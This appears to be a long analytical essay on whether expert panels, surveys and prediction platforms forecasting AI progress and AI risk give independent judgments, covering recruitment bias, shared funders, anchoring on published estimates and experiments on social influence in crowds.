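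The 42% for XPT and 28% for LEAP measure different kinds of ties, so they don't show that LEAP is about two-thirds as close to EA as XPT was. The XPT figure includes people who went to one meetup out of curiosity, whom the LEAP figure may not include. Only the LEAP figure counts someone who has an EA-funded employer but has never met an effective altruist socially. The comparison within LEAP between respondents and people who ignored the invitation may also exaggerate the difference. If the organisers had more information about respondents, they would have found more of the respondents' ties.

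Referrals can fill a panel with its members' friends. LEAP let the experts it invited recommend others, which led to 172 further invitations. To limit the problem, the organisers asked each person to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This should bring in a wider range of opinion than just asking for names, though the opponents people know are mostly those who argue with them in the same places about the same papers. A referred candidate also had to fit one of LEAP's other recruitment categories or have enough academic citations, but this rule excluded only seven of those who enrolled.

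Referrals equalled only about 4% of the names on the main lists, so they can't explain the whole gap. The organisers also invited more staff from think tanks where few people had replied. They added staff from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, although they weren't part of the population that LEAP set out to represent.

Of the 119 policy respondents, 75 came from 17 organisations. These included the Future of Life Institute, which shares a founder with Metaculus, but also AI Now and the Data & Society Research Institute, which are better known for criticising the harms AI does today than for warning about extinction. The policy group is therefore not a single community, since it spans some of the most prominent disagreements in the field.

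### What reweighting can show

Murphy and colleagues used raking, a common polling method, to try to correct for the people who didn't reply. The analyst first weights the answers so that the share of respondents with EA ties matches the share on the invitation list. The analyst then does the same for age, which slightly spoils the first match, and keeps repeating the adjustments for each characteristic until they all match the list reasonably well. LEAP used eight characteristics, including experience, continent and employment at a leading AI company.

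Weighting reduced the share of experts with EA ties from 28% of the panel to 12% but barely changed the headline results. In each of the first three waves, the median effect on the experts' forecasts was zero, and the biggest shift in any forecast was 0.38 standard deviations of the experts' answers.

This is good evidence that an excess of effective altruists didn't produce LEAP's headline numbers, but much weaker evidence that effective altruists and other experts agree. If the 28% of panelists with EA ties gave an event a 40% chance on average and everyone else gave it 20%, the panel's average would be 25.6%. Cutting the EA share to 14% would lower the average by less than three points, to 22.8%, despite the large disagreement between the groups.

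Halving the share from 28% to 14% moves the overall average by 14% of the gap between the groups' averages. Moving it by 0.1 standard deviations would therefore require a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. Medians, which LEAP mostly reports, can move even less.

Adjusting for several characteristics at once can also hide an effect. People from leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so the weighting made them count for more and people with EA ties count for less. If both groups expected faster progress than the rest of the panel, the two corrections would have partly cancelled out. A more direct test would compare the forecasts of panelists with and without EA ties, ideally treating AI company staff separately.

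Weighting also assumes that, within each group, the people who replied think like the people who didn't. An economist with no EA ties who agrees to fill in monthly surveys about AI may consider AI more important than a colleague who ignored the invitation. If the two have the same age, degree and continent, weighting by those traits can't correct for the difference.

Weighting also cannot remove an error that the whole invitation list shares, because it makes the panel more like the people the organisers invited. If nearly all of them have learnt to expect too much from AI, or too little, even a perfectly weighted panel will have the same bias.

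Weighting can change results, as it did in the economic survey. Europeans made up 60% of the economists who took part but 41% of those invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for this and for experience, which lowered the economists' growth forecasts a little and had moderate to large effects on their forecasts of how many people will be in work or looking for it. The changes were still well within the forecasters' stated uncertainty. The correction covered only the economists, although the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, could give the impression that it covered everyone. The other groups' results describe only the people who answered, as do those of LEAP's superforecasters, whose answers the institute left unweighted.

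### Who answers the surveys of AI authors

AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach in 2023, so the main doubt about its sample is whether the people who replied are representative. Because about 85% of the researchers didn't reply, the replies alone can't put any firm limits on what the median researcher thinks.

Earlier surveys suggest that people who respond can differ from those who don't in ways related to their views on AI. Murphy and colleagues note that respondents to a previous survey by Grace's team had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than nonrespondents, and that both traits were associated with expecting human-level AI sooner. In a 2014 poll by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, people working on the theory of AI were more likely both to respond and to worry about AI's effects. These surveys often collected such details but didn't use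 them to reweight the results.

AI Impacts acknowledges that safety researchers are probably keener than others to respond. LEAP's figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If 5% of AI authors work on safety and are 2.4 times as likely as others to reply, they would make up about 11% of respondents. The extra six percentage points can't move a median far unless very few other answers lie near it, so AI Impacts is probably right that safety researchers are too few to drive its headline result.

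Where respondents live may matter more. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on that previous survey, compares its median with one from a separate survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. The difference between the two surveys was much smaller than the difference between Asian and North American respondents within one of them. Two surveys could therefore disagree just because one had more respondents in Asia, or agree by accident because a difference in where their respondents lived offset a real difference in opinion.

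### Shared funders

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of this work. It recommended $1,071,000 over two years for LEAP under its programme on risks from advanced AI, according to its grant notice, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. It also funded the economic survey and ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests how well AI systems forecast. Craig Falls also funded LEAP.

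Funding alone doesn't show that a funder influenced anyone's forecast. LEAP pays its experts about $167 for each survey they complete, whatever they predict, and awards extra prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons. Their median forecasts imply much slower progress than the heads of AI companies expect, and a funder worried about advanced AI would not obviously want that result.

A funder can have a more direct effect by helping to choose the forecasters. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to explore why they disagreed. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff, along with others in the EA community, suggested the experts for the worried side. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Asking people who knew where to find each side made sense for a study of disagreement, but any agreement within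 the worried group arose partly because the people who recommended its members knew their views.

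## What do forecasters see of each other's numbers before they answer?

Two forecasters who have never met can still make the same mistake if one reads the other's number before answering. Some of this exposure is documented in websites' display rules, the background notes given to panels and the reasons forecasters write down. The rest has to be guessed, because nobody logs the headlines a forecaster has seen. Exposure can affect a crowd's accuracy only if it happened, and experiments are needed to tell whether it makes the crowd more or less accurate.

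### What the platforms show

Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens, and has also let users turn it off for themselves. At one time, users could do this only after their account had reached a certain level.

The hidden period keeps the crowd's number only from people who forecast early. The best-known AI questions on Metaculus have been open for years, so anyone who joins one today can see the number first. Because the community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, those made after the number became visible count for more than those made before. Even during the hidden period, a forecaster, or an AI system that searches the web, can read the comments, look up a similar question or check the price on Manifold.

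Metaculus staff have acknowledged that a user who always copied the community prediction would earn a high Baseline score, which compares forecasts with chance rather than with other users. They said that hiding the community prediction for a period reduces the problem somewhat, and suggested a ranking that would use only each person's last forecast before it is revealed. A crowd forecast taken just before the reveal would come closer than any other on the site to combining separate judgments.

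Manifold has to show traders the market's current probability before they trade, because it is also the price of a YES share. If the market is at 13%, traders need to know that to decide whether to buy.

A Metaculus user who trusts the crowd can enter the crowd's number, and then appears as one more forecaster who agrees. The number of forecasters on a Metaculus question can therefore overstate how many separate judgments went into it. This is less of a problem with the number of traders on Manifold, because a trader who trusts the price has no reason to trade.

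Manifold's traders can still use forecasts from other platforms. Someone who sees 30% on Metaculus and 20% on Manifold for the same question might buy YES on Manifold for that reason alone. The purchase would move Manifold's forecast closer to Metaculus's, even though no one had learnt anything new about AI.

Question pages also quote other sources. On one online forecasting question, forecasters predict what AI authors will say in the next AI Impacts survey about the chance of extremely bad long-run outcomes. The description appropriately gives the 2022 median of 5%. A forecast of 5% on that page would be a prediction of what researchers will say, but a reader who saw it in a list of AI-risk estimates could easily mistake it for a second estimate of the risk itself.

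### Numbers that XPT teams quoted

XPT provides the best record of forecasters in one source using numbers from another. Its participants worked in teams, and each team wrote up the main arguments behind its members' forecasts. Hadshar's summary of the tournament's AI timelines forecasts, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes a team that cited Metaculus for a 60% chance of human parity by 2040 and for artificial general intelligence by 2042, and said the second date had moved 15 years closer in recent months. The team also cited the AI Impacts survey's date of 2059 and noted that Ajeya Cotra, who built a well-known model of AI timelines, had recently shortened her own timelines.

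On another question, the same team counted such forecasts among the stronger arguments for an early date. It noted Metaculus's "solid track record of accuracy" and suggested deferring somewhat to people who had studied the question.

It isn't clear how many other teams did the same. Hadshar's two summaries of the AI results quote nine teams, but all the passages that cite these numbers come from one team. Another team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had been far too optimistic in the past and that their predictions should be taken with "a grain of salt".

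The superforecasters didn't copy Metaculus wholesale. Their median date for an AI system that could pass four demanding tests was 2060, while the Metaculus forecast at the time was 2040 for its stronger definition of artificial general intelligence. The two definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the 20-year gap.

### The list of earlier estimates

XPT also gave its participants other people's forecasts directly. An online commenter on the results found seven earlier estimates in the background material for the questions on AI risk: 1 in 10, 0–10%, 0.05% and four of 5%. The commenter doubted it was a coincidence that the experts' median ended up "around this same number".

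The "1 in 10" is from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* has a table of his personal forecasts of the risks to humanity. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run XPT, says that many people cited Ord's numbers although they were one person's views. The organisers wanted to find out whether other experts would give similar numbers, but showing those experts Ord's number before they answered made this harder.

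There was good reason to give everyone the same definitions. Karger says that earlier writing on AI risk used the term for anything from annoyance to extinction, so the organisers spent about six months on definitions, which could run to three pages for one question. Shared definitions let participants tell whether they disagree, and would have done so even if the material had left out the estimates.

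The reader's list mostly agrees with a table of earlier forecasts in Hadshar's summary of the AI-risk results, though the table isn't the list that participants saw. The table has 10% from Ord, 5% from Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on AI systems that seek power, and 5% from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The other two 5% figures on the list may come from expert surveys, which the reader said it included. Fodor's sceptical estimate is 0.0005% in the table but seems to appear as 0.05% in the list. As a decimal, 0.05% is 0.0005, so somebody may have misplaced a percent sign.

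The results match less closely than the reader suggested. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters, who had the same material, gave 0.38%. The AI experts did give a median of exactly 5% on a different question, the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

The earlier estimates also refer to different events from the XPT question, which was whether AI would reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100. Ord's and Carlsmith's figures are for existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential even if people survive. Ord's estimate runs to 2120 and Carlsmith's to 2070. So a forecaster who agreed with Carlsmith completely would have had no particular reason to answer 5%.

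### Anchoring or prior agreement?

The reader thought the experts had anchored on the list, unconsciously reluctant to move far from its numbers, and that this kept their estimates high. The reader also thought the superforecasters had noticed that most of the numbers came from effective altruists and discounted them.

One participant, who had put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that the list had kept estimates down. This person thought others had treated Ord's and Carlsmith's figures as the pessimists' position and hadn't wanted to seem even crazier. Both effects could have occurred, in different people. Together they would have moved the estimates toward the middle and made the experts seem to agree more than they did.

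The individual answers don't look tightly clustered, though. Apart from two much lower outliers, the 29 AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. An anchor could still have moved the median of such scattered answers, but most of the experts evidently felt free to ignore it.

Another participant described people borrowing a method rather than a number. By this person's rough recollection, about an eighth of the group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's forecast and filled in their own probabilities. Carlsmith multiplies the chances of a series of steps:

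- 65% that AI systems capable of planning and seeking power become possible and affordable
- 80% that there are strong incentives to build them
- 40% that it is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways
- 65% that some of them then do more than about $1 trillion of damage

These come to about 14%, and two more steps lower the result to 5%. The participant speculated that long chains like this tend to give about 5% whatever the truth is, because people don't go close enough to 0% or 100% at each step. For example, six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. People who used the method could have chosen every input themselves and still shared its bias, just as Barnett's chicken-sexers share the errors of a method that each discovered separately.

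In an experiment on the public, the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of very unlikely events. The median estimate of the risk of extinction fell from 5% by a factor of about a million. In response, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, doubted that the presentation of the questions had much effect on the experts and superforecasters who took part. The employee's reasons were that most of the experts already held considered views and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

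The critic replied that the effect was so large that experts could be much less suggestible than the public and still be badly affected. That is a reasonable worry about the question's format. But the experiment changed the format and the examples together, and neither change involved showing people a list of others' forecasts, so it can't show what effect the list had.

The closeness of the experts' median to the numbers on the list can't show whether the list influenced them either. The list came from published estimates by people who study AI risk, and the AI experts came from much the same field. Their median is about as likely to be close to those numbers if they already agreed with the list and ignored it as if the list influenced them.

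Round numbers weaken the evidence further, because people who think a risk is small but real often write 5%. If a third of such people would do so, at least four of seven independent estimates would be exactly 5% about one time in six.

The list came with the question, so it could have influenced forecasters before they entered their first forecasts. The small changes in forecasts during the tournament therefore don't rule out that influence.

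Answers from before the tournament would be more useful, and the organisers should have some. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked applicants some initial questions about their views on existential risk. If those answers included probabilities, someone could check whether the same people later moved toward the numbers on the list. An even better test would be to ask the question again and show the list to a random half of the participants.

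Even if no expert changed their estimate after seeing the list, the estimates might not be independent of it. An expert who already held a firm view of 5% may have formed it by reading Carlsmith's report the year before.

### Rewards for predicting each other

XPT gave participants a reason to study each other's views. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say. A participant's score depended on these predictions and not on their own forecast of the event, so the method didn't directly reward anyone for moving their own forecast towards other people's. But a list of earlier estimates is an obvious place to start when guessing what experts think.

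Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say, but superforecasters were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar's summary of the AI-risk results suggests this may be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. If so, the scores partly measure how well people know their colleagues.

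The people with the best scores also gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth by score had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group. This may be a sign that better forecasters worry less, but the top fifth was only five people, and experts who already thought like superforecasters would have found them easier to predict.

### LEAP's background notes and published results

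LEAP's experts saw a baseline of 2% for the share of work hours that generative AI assists, which was later revised to 4.1%. The revision also makes their low-end forecasts look more cautious. Murphy and colleagues asked experts for a figure that they thought the true share had a 75% chance of exceeding, and the median answer for 2030 was 9%. That is more than four times the baseline the experts saw, but only about twice the revised one.

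A baseline is a measurement, such as the number of work hours AI already assists, while the forecasts on XPT's list are judgments, such as Carlsmith's 5%. Removing the baselines might make the experts' forecasts more independent, but it would probably also make them worse, because many experts would have to guess the current figures.

Experts' median forecasts for 2030 were about seven times the current level for AI's share of US electricity, 2.5 times for the share of adults who use AI for companionship every day, and twice for private investment in AI. So experts didn't just apply a standard multiple to the current level, either.

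The experts also disagreed a great deal, even though they had read the same notes. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

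LEAP's members can read the panel's earlier results too. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results of the first three waves in November 2025, while the panel was still running. Since then, members who get a question related to an earlier one have been able to look up the panel's earlier forecasts. Mayland has seen even more, because he analysed the other panelists' written reasons, though not necessarily before making his own forecasts. If LEAP's medians move over the next few years, part of the change could come from members reading the panel's own numbers. Researchers could test for this by withholding the results of a few questions and asking those questions again.

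### What survey respondents had read

Respondents to the surveys of AI authors don't discuss their answers in teams, and at least one of the main questions doesn't show them anyone else's forecast. In that question, AI Impacts asks them to assume that machines will eventually reach a high level of intelligence and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". According to AI Impacts, every respondent in 2023 was assigned a question about extremely bad outcomes, in addition to any more specific question about extinction. If the format anchors respondents to any number, it is probably 20%, an equal share for each outcome, which is well above the median answer of 5% for the extremely bad outcome.

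It is much harder to tell what respondents had read beforehand. AI Impacts asked them how much they had thought about the social impact of very capable machines, but someone can think about that a lot without seeing a forecast.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that measured respondents' familiarity with AI safety, which it says previous surveys hadn't done. Many respondents with strong machine learning skills had had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about it were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about the risks may have made people more worried, or people who were already worried may have been more inclined to read about them.

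This finding does not fit easily with AI Impacts' result that respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. The two surveys measured different things in different samples, which may fully explain the discrepancy. The median may also have hidden a difference between the groups, because when many people answer in round numbers, it can stay at 5% while the answers on either side change quite a lot.

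If many AI researchers know little about AI safety, survey respondents may have seen less than panel members of the forecasts that circulate on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Agreement between the surveys and those forecasts would then be stronger corroboration, even though the respondents know less about the arguments. But a researcher who has never read a paper on AI safety could still have seen a forecast of "5%" in a newspaper.

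Respondents most plausibly learned of other people's views through news coverage. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and AI Impacts ran its survey that autumn. Most respondents had probably heard of the statement, and some may have remembered the 5% figure from the previous year's survey, but there is no record of how many.

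The statement gave no probability. The median answer for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2022, before the statement and the release of ChatGPT, and was still 5% in 2023. Either the publicity had little effect on the typical respondent, its effects cancelled out, or respondents' habit of giving round numbers hid a change.

The organisers' reading is easier to trace. Grace and colleagues cite both Carlsmith's report and the results of XPT, but these citations don't show what their respondents had seen. A future survey could ask respondents which published forecasts they remember, but only after they have given their own, because asking first would remind them of the numbers.

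## Does seeing other forecasts make a crowd better or worse?

Seeing others' forecasts usually makes each person's forecast more accurate. The effect on the crowd's combined forecast depends on who moves toward whom, and experiments have found both gains and losses. Most of these experiments used questions with checkable answers, such as the length of a border or a company's quarterly earnings. Studies of long-run AI forecasts can show how far people moved, but not yet whether their forecasts became more accurate.

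### Guesses that drew together

The best-known evidence that seeing others' answers can make a crowd worse is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, including how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in 12 groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw no one else's answers on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's answers on the last two. They earned money for answers close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

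When students could see others' answers, their own became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group's combined answer didn't get significantly closer to the truth. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of answers, so anyone who looked for it in the middle was more likely to miss it.

Lorenz and colleagues note, though, that the error of the combined answer fell slightly, especially when students saw only the average. The study's design may partly explain this. A few huge guesses pulled the ordinary average far too high, so the researchers judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less influence. For the murders, the ordinary average was 838 and the geometric mean was 174, when the true number was 198. The geometric mean was a little too low on all six questions. The researchers showed students the ordinary average, which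 drew low guesses upward and so may have brought the geometric mean closer to the truth.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the individual answers had improved. The original team agreed in *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues, 2011), noting that if a group's average stays equally wrong while its members' answers converge, the typical member necessarily becomes more accurate. They were concerned about the outsider who consults the group. After the students had influenced each other, asking twelve of them had less advantage over asking one, but the remaining spread of answers could still make the group look like a diverse crowd.

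Farrell's point matters most to a student who wants a better answer, while the reply matters most to someone who plans to average the students' answers. A separate criticism affects both. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, calculates that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement in group accuracy that a standard model of social influence predicts. The experiment's failure to find a significant improvement is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one.

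### Who moves whom

Becker also describes a much larger experiment, published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a plate of food. Most worked in networks of 40, where they gave an answer, saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, and revised twice. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

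In the equal networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, much as in Zurich. But the average person's error fell by 23%, and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. People in the control group improved by only 3%, and their groups' averages didn't improve significantly.

The equal networks improved because people who started closer to the truth moved less. Suppose the right answer is 100, and two people say 90 and 50, which average 70. If both move halfway to 70, they end up at 80 and 60, and the average is unchanged. If the first person instead moves only a quarter of the way, to 85, the average rises to 72.5. People near the truth also tended to be near their neighbours' average, so they had less distance to move, but they still moved less after Becker allowed for this. The groups where this tendency was strongest improved the most.

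In the networks with a central person, the answers converged almost as much, but the group's average didn't reliably improve. It moved toward the central person's first answer. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, a central person who says 120 will pull the average in the right direction, even though 120 is further from the truth than 90 is, while one who says 70 will pull it in the wrong direction.

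A Metaculus community prediction is more like the equal networks, because many people contribute to the number everyone sees. A famous personal estimate, such as Toby Ord's 1 in 10, is more like the central person's estimate, and could help or harm a crowd of AI forecasters depending on whether it is too high or too low. Nobody knows whether the people with the most accurate views on extinction are also the least likely to change them, as they were with jars of sweets.

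Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of network centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. This is a reason for caution with forecasts of AI risk, where the XPT experts' answers ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. In a group like that, a few very high answers can put the average far above the median, so moving toward the average would raise most people's forecasts whether or not the high answers were right.

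### Earnings forecasts made blind

In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) tested social influence on Estimize, a site that collects forecasts of companies' earnings per share from financial professionals, students and others. Its pages normally showed the current average and individual users' forecasts. In 2015 Da and Huang hid these from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies. They matched each blind forecast with one made within a day of it by a user who could see everything.

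The blind forecasts were individually less accurate, but their average was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of 103 cases. Users who could see the crowd's forecast gave less weight to their own information, so some of it never reached the average. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, which looks too low: a fair coin would land heads at least 62 times in 103 about 2% of the time. But their earlier records show the same pattern. In 59% of 2,127 earnings announcements, the average forecast of users who hadn't looked at the page beat that of users who had.

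In the pilot, blind users could revise their forecasts as soon as they saw everyone else's. Individual forecasts became more accurate for 10 of the 13 companies, but the average forecast became less accurate, also for 10 of the 13.

Most of these losses in accuracy were tiny. For Apple, which had 133 forecasters, revision made the average forecast worse by a hundredth of a cent per share. For Gilead, one of the two companies where revision helped, the gain was almost three cents. Across all 13 companies, the average forecast missed by about 23 cents both before and after revision. So seeing the crowd's forecasts hurt accuracy more often than it helped in the pilot, but the total gain was about as large as the total loss.

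Estimize found the results convincing enough that, from November 2015, it hid other users' forecasts from everyone at first. Its average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time in the year after the switch. Other things may also have changed between the two periods. For companies with more than 30 forecasts, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance.

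Even the blind users weren't fully independent, because they could still see Wall Street's average. The experiment therefore measured the effect of hiding one crowd's forecast from people who could still see another's. Metaculus users are in much the same position while the community prediction is hidden.

Da and Huang also found influential users, who resembled Becker's central person. Users relied more on the crowd when the page included forecasts from these influential users, whom Da and Huang identified partly by how often others viewed them. Past accuracy had no effect on this measure of influence. When influential users raised their forecasts on a day the company's shares did badly, the final average tended to become less accurate.

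### Teams that share reasons

The students in Zurich and the people in Becker's networks exchanged only numbers. Forecasters can also exchange news and arguments, which seems to help them more. The Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's team in the ACE tournament, tested both kinds of exchange on geopolitical questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how the project randomly assigned 1,593 people in its first year. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see how the crowd's forecasts were distributed, and some worked in teams of up to 25. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no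 questions scores 0.5. On questions open for at least a month, people without training in probability had these average scores:

| How they worked | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In teams | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Seeing the crowd's numbers made only a small difference to this group. It helped people with probability training more, lowering their last-week score from 0.29 to 0.23, but trained people in teams did even better, at 0.19. Team members weren't systematically shown each other's forecasts, so much of their advantage probably came from shared articles and discussion. Those who commented more were also somewhat more accurate, though this may be because keen forecasters both comment more and forecast better.

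The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of teamwork, because team members were also trained to hold each other to high standards of evidence. It also measures only individual accuracy, which can improve while the crowd's average gets worse, as usually happened on Estimize. The table therefore can't show whether the average forecast of 25 teammates would beat that of 25 people working alone.

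### Better forecasts that add less

These results are compatible because a forecaster can become more accurate while also becoming more like the others. Suppose ten people each forecast the date of an AI milestone. Each typically misses by 10 years, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.3. By the formula for averaging dependent sources, their average typically misses by 6.1 years.

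Suppose that after a discussion each person typically misses by only 8 years, but the correlation has risen to 0.7. Their average now typically misses by 6.8 years, which is worse than before the discussion, even though each person has improved. If the correlation had risen only to 0.5, the average would typically miss by 5.9 years, which is better than before.

In the first case, asking ten people instead of one reduces the typical error by 3.9 years before the discussion but by only 1.2 years after it. Someone who can consult only one forecaster should therefore choose one who has talked to the others, but averaging ten forecasts may work better if the forecasters haven't talked.

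Organisers can collect forecasts both before and after people see each other's, as Estimize did in its pilot. The first set records what each person thought separately, and the second includes what they learnt. XPT did this too, so we can see how much its discussions changed forecasts about AI.

### Months of paid persuasion

XPT's experts and superforecasters first made their forecasts privately, then spent four months explaining and debating them online. Participants whose comments and explanations their teammates found most useful won cash prizes. During the tournament, the AI experts' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

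The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. The gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell. The superforecasters' median also fell, which by itself would have widened the gap.

Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that persuasion was "largely a wash". He was wary of the statistical test that found some convergence on AI extinction because it treats the forecasts as independent. He also thought the experts might have become less worried after seeing news during the tournament that AI safety was getting more attention. Dropout could also have lowered the experts' median without anyone changing their mind, unless the earlier and later medians cover the same people. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with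 about a fifth of the superforecasters.

Karger read many of the debates as they happened. In some, an expert cited Ord's estimate, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and neither made any progress. In others, one person pointed out a fact the other had missed, and the one who had missed it changed their forecast.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they faced little risk of an embarrassing result. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. This pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits an honest belief that AI will advance slowly at first and then very fast. Karger said in the interview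 that a flat line and the start of an exponential curve are hard to tell apart.

Participants offered more ordinary explanations afterwards. One said that experts and superforecasters had already been working for months when they met, and that posting was optional. Another had lost motivation. A third found comment threads a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. These are all recollections or guesses, but some imply that more effort and better conversation would bring the two sides closer.

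### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with its 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and the 11 worried experts suggested by Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried expert spent 31.

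The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said this was because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since GPT-4's release.

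Low effort is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much either. Participants disagreed partly about how quickly the world can change and how far to trust arguments with many steps.

The two sides had different headline forecasts but agreed more closely on some other questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

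The institute chose the sceptics for their scepticism, which limits what we can conclude from their resistance. As one participant noted online, failing to convince people selected for disagreeing with you is very different from failing to convince superforecasters picked at random. One of the two sceptics who weren't superforecasters replied that the result was still informative, because the sceptics could have found flaws in their earlier thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. This seems right, and the same reasoning applies to the worried group, whose members could have lowered their estimates much further than they did.

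### Herding within a group

The gap between experts and superforecasters in XPT did not close, as it would have if participants had moved toward the tournament's overall crowd. The Zurich students' answers converged within five rounds, whereas the two sides in the 2023 project barely moved in eight weeks. The students had little reason to prefer their own guesses about the number of murders in Switzerland, while a forecaster who has a settled view on AI and already has a reason to distrust the other side has much more reason to keep their own forecast.

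So there is little sign of herding across the two camps, but people can still follow others in their own camp. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk over the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks people would probably treat a change in their peers' views as a sign of new evidence, and not just feel pressure to conform. It is sensible to learn from trusted colleagues in this way, but it can also spread one colleague's mistake to the others.

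Herding within each group can leave the gap between the groups' medians unchanged. Suppose three worried forecasters give a catastrophe 10%, 25% and 40%, and three sceptics give it 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2%. If everyone moves halfway toward their own group's median, the worried forecasters end up at 17.5%, 25% and 32.5%, and the sceptics at 0.075%, 0.1% and 0.15%. The spread within each group has halved, but the medians are still 25% and 0.1%, so a report that gave only the medians would show no sign of social influence.

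A better test for XPT would compare the spread of each group's private first forecasts with the spread of its final ones, but it would miss any influence from before the tournament. The Good Judgment Project put its first 60 superforecasters into five teams of 12 in 2012, and they outperformed everyone else. Mellers and colleagues argue that working together made them more skilled. It may also have given them shared habits, such as starting from how often similar things have happened before, which would make all their AI forecasts too low if AI turned out to be unlike anything before it.

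The worried participants could share an error in the same way, because they learnt from the same colleagues what a realistic forecast looks like. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the 11 of them would count as about 1.4 independent forecasters, even if they disagreed firmly with the sceptics.

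## Do AI systems that forecast add an independent source?

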